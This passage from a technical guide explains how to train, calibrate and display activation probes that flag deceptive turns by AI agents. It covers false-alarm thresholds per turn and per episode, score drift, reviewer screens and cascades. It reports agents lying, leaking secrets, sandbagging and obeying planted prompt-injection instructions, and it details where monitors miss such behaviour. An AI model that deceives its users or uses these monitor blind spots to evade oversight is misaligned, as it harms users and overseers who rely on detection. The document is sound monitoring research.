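Even a small rate of labeling errors can matter for a strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of FIBS labels are wrong. If a calibration set of 1,000 turns labeled benign had the same error rate, about seven would be deceptive. If the probe scored those seven highest, they would make up seven of the ten turns above a threshold set to flag 1% of the set, and the threshold would be too high. Reviewers should check the highest-scoring "benign" turns by hand before the operator fixes a threshold.

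### When replay is good enough

Most operators will train on saved transcripts, so they need to know whether replaying a transcript through the model reproduces the original activations closely enough. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using monitors that predict whether a hint changed a model's answer. These monitors are small trainable additions to the model that read its stored computations, which makes them more flexible than a linear probe. On Qwen3-14B, replaying the exact tokens through the same model, with the same software versions, numerical precision and batch size, gave almost the same results as using the live computations.

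They then changed the transcripts and trained new monitors on each version, across four models. Packing the conversation into one tagged message lowered the average AUROC by 0.004 to 0.014, and adding a system prompt lowered it by up to 0.022. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.067 to 0.102, partly because rewording a prompt can change what the model does. On Qwen3-14B, 17% of the test examples had a different label after paraphrasing, so an operator who paraphrases transcripts to get more training data may need to label them again.

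Oldfield and colleagues found these small losses from formatting when they trained and tested each monitor on the same format. An operator who trains on one format and deploys on another could lose far more. The transcripts were also short, at no more than about 6,000 tokens, and the answers were single tokens.

It is also reasonable to train the probe on other agents' transcripts replayed through the monitored model. FIBS contains hardly any text written by the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, but the probes still ranked those models' own agent steps well.

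Replaying transcripts through a different model can work when the transcript itself contains the contradiction, as with Zhang and colleagues' probe for falsification. But if two agents write the same words and only one is lying, the other model computes identical activations for both transcripts, so no probe on those activations can tell which agent is lying. A probe trained on the other model's activations also cannot run on the agent's own, so the operator has to keep replaying transcripts through that model in deployment.

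### Keeping related episodes together

All episodes from one task should stay in the same set for training, just as they do for calibration. FIBS keeps all examples built from the same source prompt together. For agents, any synthetic dialogue based on a task should stay with that task's episodes, and dialogues from the same template should also stay together. With only 12 templates, a random split of the dialogues would put nearly every template in both the training and test data.

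Even with a clean split, a probe can still learn a clue that is present in every environment. If deceptive turns in the training data come later on average, depth in the episode will predict the label by itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues balance FIBS by label, control for length and number of messages, and limit each family to 8,000 examples so that no single setting dominates.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) adds another check, a "null probe" trained to distinguish two random groups of honest agents. The null probe scores near chance, and the paper presents this as evidence that its main probe does not rely on incidental differences. The test is too weak to show this because a random split removes any systematic difference between the groups. It would be more useful to split honest turns by depth in the episode, or by whether a tool had failed,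 and check whether the deception probe also separates those groups.

### Training on varied styles

Kumar gives the clearest evidence that more varied training data can restore separation. In the test of Gemma 3 with eight answer styles, each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples. One probe was trained on plain answers to factual questions plus four of the styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic). The table compares its AUROC on the other four styles with that of a probe trained at the same layer on plain answers only.

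| Unseen style | 4B, plain training | 4B, varied training | 27B, plain training | 27B, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Varied training helped most with the two styles that caused the most trouble, but on the 27-billion-parameter model the choice of layer mattered more. The plain probe's mean in Kumar's first experiment was 0.485, and switching from layer 27 to layer 34 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the rise from there to 0.983. An operator who retrains a probe should use varied data to choose the layer again, because layers that look equally good on plain data can differ greatly on other data.

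The unseen styles also overlapped with the training data. Their questions came from the same pool, and in every style the system prompt for deceptive answers began with the same sentence, "Deliberately give a false answer." The probe could do well by detecting the effect of that sentence. Kumar's finding that the probe scores failed lies as highly as successful ones is consistent with this.

Retraining probes at the layer that suited the test dataset also did not help Kumar detect other kinds of deception. The mean AUROC across datasets fell slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574 on the largest model. An agent forty turns into a task differs from the training data in depth, tools and recent events as well as style. Varying the first three in the training data is a sensible extension of Kumar's method, but Kumar did not test it in this experiment.

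### Restricting the probe to a few components

Yoo and Skapars leave the training data alone and limit what the probe can learn from it. They average the activations over each response, standardise them, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training activations vary most. They keep the first 100 directions, v₁ to v₁₀₀, and train a logistic regression on a small subset S:

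s = b + Σ_(k∈S) a_k (v_k·x)

Here x is the standardised activation and a_k is the learned weight of component k. The result is still a linear probe, with weights Σ a_k v_k, so it takes no more compute to run, but it cannot use directions outside the subset.

The weights always come from the role-playing data, but Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the test dataset to choose the components that gave their best results. Their search starts with an empty set, repeatedly adds the component that most improves AUROC on those examples, and stops when the gain is 0.001 or less. They chose components on four-fifths of each test dataset and measured performance on the remaining fifth. The search kept between 8 and 15 components on average.

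A second method needs no test data. GPT-5-mini read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The team ran this twice. No component was rated above 6, and the team kept the 19 rated 6 both times.

| Probe | AUROC, reports on insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
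|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

The search uses test labels, and an operator who has those labels could do slightly better by training on them directly. The search mainly shows that the role-playing data contained enough information for a probe that transfers. Simpler rules for choosing components did not find such a probe. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe helped no more than using all the activations, and choosing those with the most variance did far worse than the search on both datasets in the table.

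The method based on GPT-5-mini is more practical, but its results are uneven. It closed 78% of the gap to the search on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The training set had only 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses. The team removed responses with ambiguous labels, including 218 of the 473 insider-trading reports, but an operator has to score ambiguous turns too. The responses were short enough to average over, and AUROC was the only measure. In long episodes, some of the largest components may reflect depth or the latest tool result. A language model might recognise and reject these components, but the study included no data from long episodes.

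### A held-out environment and a new calibration

The final test of a retrained probe should use an environment that was not used in training, because results on held-out data similar to the training data can favour the wrong design. The table shows this for four of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The validation data came from FIBS but shared no source prompts with the training set, while SHADE-Arena was not used in training at all.

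| Probe design | AUROC on FIBS validation data | SHADE-Arena steps detected at a 1% false positive rate (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Set of linear probes | 0.969 | 45.6% |
| Set of small neural networks | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Covariance probe | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| Small transformer | 0.999 | 29.9% |

The two designs with nearly perfect validation scores detected the fewest steps in the new environment. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the validation figures for the first two designs are averages over single layers. On Kimi K3, the two designs with the best validation scores also did best in SHADE-Arena, so validation results are sometimes a good guide, but an operator cannot know in advance when they will be.

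The environment is held out only if the operator also doesn't use it to choose the layer, the tokens or the wording of a follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions on the BashArena transcripts and reported their main results with the one that usually worked best, so those results are probably a little optimistic. An operator with several environments can save one for a single final test and compare designs by leaving out each of the others in turn. The final test, like the calibration set, needs long and difficult episodes, and the operator should report false positives and detections at a threshold set on other data.

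Every retrained probe needs a new calibration, even if it ranks turns much as the old one did. Its scores are on a different scale, and a change in the training settings alone can move them. Suppose an operator trains one probe on 10 deceptive and 1,750 honest turns, with extra weight on the deceptive turns to balance the classes, and then retrains it without that weight. In a well-fitted logistic regression, this change lowers every score by about ln 175, or 5.2, so the old threshold would miss nearly all the deceptive turns.

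After retraining the probe, the operator has to refit the thresholds, group means and probability mappings on episodes that were not in its training data. If difficult episodes from the old calibration set went into that training data, the operator needs to collect and label other difficult episodes to replace them.

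## Setting alarm thresholds for turns and for whole episodes

Before fitting a threshold, the operator has to decide whether to measure the false positive rate per turn or per episode. The choice depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm sends one turn to a reviewer, the rate per turn determines the workload. If an alarm stops the agent, a single flagged turn ends the episode, so the operator needs to know what fraction of benign episodes contain at least one flagged turn.

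### How false alarms add up

False alarms add up over turns in the same way as over tokens. If each of a benign episode's n turns exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

As Gao calculates, a 5% rate becomes 22.6% over 5 independent opportunities for an alarm, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20.

Zhang and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns, and their episodes average 16 turns. If the probe scored every turn and the turns were independent, these thresholds would flag about 15%, 28% and 56% of benign 16-turn episodes. This estimate is only a rough guide. The published AUROC implies that the 1% threshold flagged at most 7 of the 295 negative test episodes, or 2.4%.

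Using the average episode length also understates how often long episodes are flagged. If half of all benign episodes have 4 turns and the other half have 28, a 5% false-alarm rate per turn flags 19% of the short ones and 76% of the long ones. An operator who stops every flagged agent would mostly interrupt long tasks, where the most work would be lost.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more deception. In the earlier invented example, a threshold of −1.67 flagged 1% of benign turns and detected 95% of deceptive ones. To flag only 1% of benign episodes with 16 independent turns, the operator has to raise the threshold to −0.77, which detects 78% of deceptive turns.

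### Separate thresholds for review and for stopping the agent

Raghav measured both kinds of false positive rate for the probe that predicts when an agent will leak a secret. The table gives the results on the Qwen3-32B test episodes. "Benign" episodes are those in which another agent kept asking for the secret and the target never revealed it.

| Threshold | Benign turns flagged | Benign episodes flagged | Leaking turns caught | Leaking episodes flagged by the first leak |
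|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of control turns | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 30 of 51 (59%) | 31 of 38 (82%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Flags about 5% of benign episodes | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

The first threshold would be tolerable for review but would stop more than half of the benign episodes. The second rarely interrupts a benign agent but misses about three-quarters of the leaks. Raghav chose the second threshold to show the trade-off and did so on the same test episodes, so its results are slightly optimistic.

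Flags clustered within benign episodes, appearing in 59% of them, whereas independent flags would have appeared in about 69%. Part of this clustering may be due to differences in episode length, since longer episodes have more turns to flag. The control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret, showed hardly any clustering, with 16 flagged turns spread over 12 of 19 episodes. An operator therefore can't rely on clustering to keep the share of flagged episodes low.

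The other model, gpt-oss-20b, shows the same gap between turn and episode false-alarm rates. The probe on its private reasoning flagged 2.4% of benign turns, but those turns were spread across 7 of 27 benign episodes (26%).

The operator also has to set the per-episode threshold on data the probe wasn't trained on. Raghav set one on training episodes, and it flagged 29% of benign test episodes instead of about 5%.

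Raghav recommends two thresholds. A lenient per-turn threshold sends the turn for further checks before the agent acts, and a strict per-episode threshold stops the agent. The further checks should use different information from the probe, such as the drafted reply. When Raghav required a text-based detector reading the same input to agree with the probe before stopping an episode, the best combination caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10 at the same limit on false alarms.

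Even the lenient threshold could create too much review work in ordinary traffic. In the test, 31 of the 129 turns it flagged were leaks, but leaks were common there, occurring in 38 of the 89 episodes. If only one turn in 1,000 leaked and the true and false positive rates per turn stayed the same, about 1.5% of flagged turns would be leaks.

### Calibrating on the highest score in each episode

To control the false-alarm rate per episode, the operator can use each benign episode's highest turn score as a single calibration value. An episode raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this works regardless of how the turns depend on one another. The alarm can still go off mid-episode, at the first turn whose score exceeds the threshold.

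The operator also has to allow for chance in the calibration data. With few episodes, their highest scores may happen to be low, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, developed a general method for keeping a classifier's false positive rate below a chosen limit. Gao applies the same idea to activation probes:

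1. Collect m independent benign episodes that played no part in training the probe, and record the highest turn score in each.
2. Rank these m values from highest to lowest.
3. Choose the false positive rate α that benign episodes may have, and the acceptable chance δ that the true rate will be higher than α.
4. Find the largest rank r that satisfies the condition below, and use the r-th highest value as the threshold.
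5. Raise an alarm only if a score is strictly above the threshold. If no rank satisfies the condition, set no threshold.

The condition is

Σ_(j=0)^(r−1) C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m−j) ≤ δ

To derive this, let q be the score that exactly a share α of all benign episodes exceed. A threshold below q raises false alarms on more than a share α of benign episodes. The r-th highest calibration value is below q only if fewer than r of the m calibration episodes exceed q, and the sum is the probability that fewer than r do. Tied scores only make the result more cautious, because a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm.

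For r = 1, where the threshold is the highest value of all, the condition becomes (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, this gives 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 benign episodes. The table shows the minimum for other rates and ranks, all at 95% confidence.

| Threshold | 10% of benign episodes | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Second-highest value | 46 | 93 | 473 |
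| Third-highest value | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Collecting more than the minimum is worthwhile. A threshold at the highest of 59 values has a true false positive rate of only 1.7% on average, so it sacrifices some detection for certainty. With 372 benign units, as in one of Gao's tests, the 12th-highest value qualifies and the average rate rises to 3.2%, much closer to the permitted 5%. More data also limits the damage from labelling errors, because when the threshold is the highest value, a single deceptive episode mislabelled as benign can set it far too high.

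These numbers are counts of independent episodes. A thousand turns from 30 episodes provide only 30 values, and rerunning the same task may add little. AgentDecept is built from 257 original tasks, so if each task counts as one independent unit, calibrating on all of them would still not be enough to certify a 1% rate.

A guarantee for all traffic also puts only a loose limit on the false-alarm rate in any one environment. To certify a 5% rate in each of four environments, with 95% confidence that all four thresholds keep within that rate, the operator can allow each threshold a 1.25% chance of exceeding it. That takes 86 benign episodes per environment, or 344 in total.

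When there are too few episodes to certify the target rate, the operator can collect more or accept a higher rate. For example, forty benign episodes can certify a rate of about 7.2% but not 5%.

Some methods need fewer episodes because they give a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds that keep the false positive rate below a limit on average over possible calibration sets with thresholds that keep it below the limit with high confidence. For a 5% limit on average, 19 benign episodes are enough. But a threshold set at the highest of 19 values has a 38% chance of a true false positive rate above 5%, and an operator has only one calibration set. The average guarantee is better suited to someone who sets many thresholds and can tolerate some bad ones.

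### Gao's tests in four settings

Gao used this procedure to set thresholds for 5% and 10% false positive rates, with 95% confidence, and applied them unchanged to test data. The probes predicted whether an input was high-stakes, whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, whether an agent in AgentDojo would carry out planted instructions, and whether an agent would fail a task in the business software of ST-WebAgentBench. The two agent tests used Qwen2.5-7B, and Gao fixed the rules for both before generating the test data. Gao had seen earlier results on the other two datasets.

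The table gives the results for the probes alone. Each false positive rate refers to the unit in the first column.

| Setting and unit | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False positives and detection at the 5% setting | False positives and detection at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, per input | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% and 50.0% | 2.0% and 64.6% |
| Refusals, per request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% and 71.9% | 8.7% and 77.8% |
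| AgentDojo, last token, per case of ten attempts | 100 | 0.803 | 0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation, per case of ten attempts | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% and 0% | 0% and 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, per task template | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no probe achieved it, though the reasons differ. ST-WebAgentBench had too little calibration data. Its test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but many came from variants of the same tasks, and only 23 independent benign templates were available for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% rate. An alarm calibrated on so few templates could never go off, so it would produce no false positives.

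With 69 high-stakes calibration inputs, the 5% threshold had to be set at the highest benign score. It flagged only 1.0% of benign test inputs, so some of the missed detections are due to the small calibration set. The refusal calibration set was much larger, and the main problem there was overlap between the classes. Even an ordinary 5% threshold, without the allowance for chance, would have detected only 74.8% of refusals.

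The two AgentDojo failures described earlier, missed attacks and excess false alarms, came from different probes. The probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 10% setting it detected only four of the 38 unsafe cases, with no false alarms. At the same setting, the probe on the prompt's last token detected 20 unsafe cases but also flagged 14 of 75 benign ones (18.7%). A monitor that combined this last-token probe with text features flagged 15 benign cases (20.0%).

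The AUROC of 0.92 is also measured on single attempts, while the detection rate is measured on whole cases. This difference may explain part of the drop, since a threshold for ten attempts has to be higher than a threshold for one.

A badly estimated threshold did not cause the excess false alarms. If the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration data, the last-token probe's true false-alarm rate would be at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence. The observed rate was twice that. The new user tasks in the test set may have been enough to shift the scores, but the study does not identify the cause.

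Adding activations to a text-based predictor raised detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and by 11 for refusals. It added nothing in AgentDojo, where the combined monitor and the text-based one made the same decision on all 38 unsafe cases at the 10% setting.

### Why Gao counted ten attempts as one case

In AgentDojo, Gao ran each combination of user task and planted attack ten times, with some randomness in the agent's choices. An attempt was scored only if it reached the first model call after the planted tool result, and 602 of the 1,165 completed attempts did so. All attempts at one combination form a case, which has up to two scores:

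Z⁻ = the highest score among its safe attempts

Z⁺ = the highest score among its unsafe attempts

The false positive rate is the share of cases whose Z⁻ exceeds the threshold, and the detection rate is the share whose Z⁺ does. Of the 82 cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so each of these counts towards both rates and can produce both a false alarm and a detection.

This unit suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times and for which a false alarm on any attempt is a problem. An operator whose agent runs each task once, or whose system stops retrying after the first alarm, needs a new calibration.

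Gao checked how much the choice matters by recalculating the results for fewer attempts, with a new threshold each time. At the 10% setting, the combined monitor had a false positive rate of 11.8% for one attempt, 10.9% for three, 10.6% for five and 20.0% for ten. The rate was far above 10% only with all ten attempts. The comparison can't establish why, because Gao made it after seeing the main results and the smaller units contain only 34 to 66 benign cases.

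Results for single attempts varied even more. Only four of the ten sets of single attempts had enough benign calibration cases for a 5% threshold. All ten had enough for a 10% threshold, but the combined monitor's detection rate at that threshold ranged from 0% to 95.7% depending on which attempt Gao used. The last-token probe's 52.6% detection rate is therefore a poor predictor of the detection rate for an agent that makes one attempt.

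The AgentDojo results have other limits. Gao planned for at least 40 unsafe cases but got 38, so the study formally classes the test as too small. The false alarm rate, based on 14 false alarms in 75 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of 10.6% to 29.3%. The test covers one model, one layer and one type of attack, and Gao did not measure the burden of reviews or interrupted tasks. The test shows that a carefully set threshold can fail on new tasks, but it can't show how often.

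### Per-turn corrections, episode maxima and sequential tests

A simpler way to limit false alarms per episode is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate among the turns. For a 5% rate over 16 turns, each turn gets a threshold that 0.31% of benign scores exceed. The chance of at least one alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each turn, so the limit holds however the turns' scores depend on one another. But the method needs a fixed maximum number of turns, and when neighbouring turns tend to exceed their thresholds together, the actual false alarm rate falls well below the permitted rate.

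*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared this correction with calibration on the maximum. The monitor in the paper tracks an image generator over 18 steps and predicts whether the result will copy a training image. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected thresholds flagged 1.7% to 2.1% of benign runs, while the threshold on the maximum flagged 4.4% to 5.0%. Both methods detected more than 99% of copies, but the threshold on the maximum raised the alarm earlier.

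The correction also required at least 359 benign runs, compared with 19 for the maximum. Both figures are for a guarantee that holds on average. For an agent with up to 60 turns, the correction would need 1,199 runs. Detection was so easy in this experiment that the stricter thresholds barely reduced it, which would probably not be true of a deception probe.

Making no correction is worse. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan engine maintenance. When calibrated on separate time windows, the monitor wrongly made the agent abstain an average of 9.8% of the time on engines run until they failed, which was above the target rate. Calibrating over each engine's whole history brought the rate below the target on both datasets.

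Separate thresholds for each turn have the advantage of following changes in benign scores with depth. A single threshold has to suit the depth where benign scores are highest, which makes it insensitive at other depths. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) avoids this problem in a failure monitor for robots. It estimates the usual score at each step, rescales each run's deviations from it, and calibrates on the largest rescaled deviation in each run. An operator can do much the same with a probe by normalising the scores at each depth before taking each episode's maximum. The episodes used to estimate the normalisation statistics must be separate from those used to set the threshold.

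A maximum also ignores evidence that builds up slowly. If an agent misleads its user through small omissions, ten moderately high scores may mean more than one very high score. Sequential tests can add up such evidence. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use the ratio

L_t = (probability density of the scores so far in bad episodes) / (their density in good episodes)

In the experiments, a bad episode is one that ends with a wrong answer. If the ratio is exact, its average over good episodes stays at 1 after every turn. Because the ratio is also never negative and has no tendency to rise in good episodes, Ville's inequality implies that it reaches 1/α in at most a share α of them. A threshold of 20 would therefore keep false alarms to at most 5% of good episodes, however long they are, and setting it would require no calibration data.

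In practice the operator has to estimate the ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step on all the scores up to that point and divide its odds of a bad outcome by the overall odds. Errors in this estimate break the guarantee, and on two of their three main datasets a version that relied on the guarantee exceeded the permitted rate. They therefore return to the earlier procedure of recording the highest estimated ratio in each good episode and setting the threshold from the ranked values.

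On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps, the false positive rate was capped at 40% per episode, which is more than most operators would accept. The sequential test detected 78% of failed episodes and flagged 31% of successful ones. A threshold on the highest raw score detected only 36% of failed episodes but flagged only 12% of successful ones. The raw scores were probabilities that a language model wrote as text. Many may have been identical, which would have prevented the threshold from getting closer to the 40% cap. A probe's scores rarely tie, so the sequential test might have a smaller advantage with probes.

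Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from the sequential approach. In their tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, a single threshold on the raw score was competitive overall. The sequential test detected more attacks in one set of conversations and fewer in the other. One version exceeded the permitted rates of 5% and 10% on one model. The single threshold raised alarms earlier, but the comparison counts only the bad outputs that each method caught, so a method that misses the difficult cases can look faster.

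| Method | Benign episodes for a 5% rate over 16 turns | Labelled deceptive episodes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for each turn | 319 for a guarantee on average | None | Too strict if scores in neighbouring turns are related |
| Threshold on the episode maximum | 19 on average, 59 with 95% confidence | None | Does not add up weak evidence |
| Sequential test with a calibrated threshold | The same as for the maximum, plus others to estimate the ratio | Enough to estimate the ratio at each turn | Hard to estimate when deception is rare |

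For most deception probes, the episode's maximum score is the sensible starting point because it needs no deceptive examples. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled episodes were enough for their test, but they were testing for failed answers, which are far more common than deception. None of these comparisons used activation probes on agents.

### No guarantee survives a change in the traffic

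All these methods assume that the calibration episodes and new benign episodes come from the same distribution. If benign scores rise in a new environment, more of them exceed the threshold. A larger calibration set from the old environment doesn't correct this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate in the old environment.

Statisticians can limit the size of the error, but only in terms of how much the traffic has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove such limits using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. In the simplest case, a threshold meant to flag a share α of benign episodes will flag at most

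α + (total variation distance between old and new benign episodes)

on average. In the invented example, an upward offset of 1 raises the false positive rate per response from 1% to 9%. The total variation distance between the old and new benign scores is 38%, so the formula guarantees only that the rate will be no more than 39%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that this distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions. An operator who has enough benign episodes from the new environment to estimate it would do better to count how many exceed the threshold.

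The guarantees also cover only false alarms, so they offer no protection against a fall in deceptive scores.

Reviewed episodes from the environment where the agent will run are therefore more useful than a larger number from elsewhere. *ConfGuard* likewise requires calibration engines from the operating conditions the monitor will encounter, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* states that its guarantee is only approximate for tasks outside its calibration data. In a new environment, an operator can start with alarms that only request a review, then let them stop the agent once at least 59 independent benign episodes from that environment support a 5% threshold.

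## Showing scores to reviewers and keeping thresholds current

Reviewers usually see only the episodes that trigger an alarm. Drift therefore changes their workload, and they can easily mistake this for a change in how the agents behave.

### How drift looks from the review queue

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 episodes a week, of which 10 are bad, and the alarm detects 80% of the bad ones. The table compares a correctly set threshold with two kinds of drift. The last row assumes that benign and bad scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

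| Invented week | False alarms | Bad episodes flagged | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of benign episodes flagged | 100 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5% of benign episodes flagged | 500 | 8 | 508 | 1.6% |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 4 | 4 | 9 | 50% |

When scores drift upward, more episodes trigger alarms. At ten minutes per episode, the weekly review workload grows from 18 hours to 85, and more than 98% of the alarms are false. Reviewers will notice the increase, but they may start clearing alarms without reading them properly.

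Downward drift raises the number of missed bad episodes from two to about six, yet it makes the monitor look better. The queue almost empties, and half of the remaining alarms are real, so a manager could conclude that the agents have improved and the probe has become more precise.

### What a review screen should show

A percentile among benign episodes of similar length from the same environment is easier for most reviewers to interpret than a raw score of 2.3. Raghav plots the scores of leaking episodes similarly, as percentiles among all of a model's scored turns. The median score jumps to about the 95th to 98th percentile at the turn that leaks the secret, although individual episodes vary.

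A reviewer could misread "99th percentile" as a 99% chance of deception. In the example, only 7% of the alarms above that percentile are real, so the screen should also show what share of recent alarms reviewers confirmed.

The screen should show which calibration set the percentile is based on and the date of that set. If an episode is longer than any in the set, or comes from an environment the set doesn't cover, the screen should show that instead of the percentile. Gao similarly recommends that dashboards show error rates per task or trajectory, and omit them for thresholds supported by too little data.

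Reviewers also need to know which turns raised the score. If the episode's score is its highest token score, the screen can highlight that token. With a rolling average, it can highlight a window, but with a mean over the whole episode, there may be no specific part to highlight. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interface for detecting AI-written text that shades each token by how strongly an internal feature responds to it. The same shading would work for a probe's token scores.

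Shading shows where a score came from but not whether the agent did anything wrong. Raghav's probe, for example, also flagged permitted disclosures. The screen should therefore show the user's instruction and the relevant tool results next to the highlighted turn.

### What user studies have tested

These suggestions are recommendations. User studies have tested other ways of presenting agent transcripts, but without probe scores, and their results are mixed.

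Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often because of something several steps earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private. Each participant used one of four screens and made 12 decisions.

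| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a chronological log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

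Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

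Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If they missed the eight bad episodes in the example's queue at the same rate, they would clear about two of them, and the system would catch only six of the ten. They might do worse on that queue, because only 7% of its alarms are real, while half of the requests in the study were unsafe.

The design by Hossain and colleagues shows missing evidence as missing, instead of treating it as safe or as a violation. This supports marking uncalibrated episodes, but the study did not separately test the effect of showing missing evidence this way.

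A clearer display can also make reviewers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

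People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the first study, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. A reviewer checking for deception therefore needs the tool's own record as well as the agent's account.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result for a viewer of long agent runs. Eight participants answered 93% of questions about the runs correctly, compared with 80% using an existing dashboard. The questions tested whether people could find information, which is easier than judging whether an agent misled its user.

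### Sending uncertain cases to a second check

An operator can reduce the number of cases that people review by setting two thresholds. The system accepts episodes below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower but more accurate check. Kramár and colleagues tested this arrangement, called a cascade, on requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They used a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the rest.

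Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the probe alone had 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, but sending more prompts eventually made the results worse. One cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. If all prompts cost about the same to classify, that cascade must have sent far fewer than 8% of them to Flash.

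The evidence for these rankings is weak. The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the published curves come from trying different thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The experiment also covers single inputs and conversations, not agent episodes. It shows that a cascade can save a lot of money without an obvious loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the 8% figure would suit an agent operator.

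Score drift affects a cascade as it does any other use of a threshold. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and 8% of them lie above the lower threshold. If all scores rise by one standard deviation, that share grows to 34%, and the workload of the second check grows with it. If all scores fall by one standard deviation, the share shrinks to 0.8%, and many bad episodes never reach the second check. So it is worth tracking the share of cases sent to the second check.

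Raghav tested requiring a text-based detector to agree with the probe, and the results were less encouraging. The table shows how many of the 38 leaking episodes each arrangement caught with the best thresholds found on the test data.

| Arrangement | At most 5% of benign episodes stopped | At most 10% stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10 | 17 |
| Probe and an untrained language-model monitor | 5 | 11 |
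| Probe and a trained word-based classifier | 9 | 15 |

The pairings had more thresholds to tune, which should have helped them, but neither beat the probe. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain. At the 5% limit, the 95% interval for the probe alone runs from 3% to 58% of leaking episodes.

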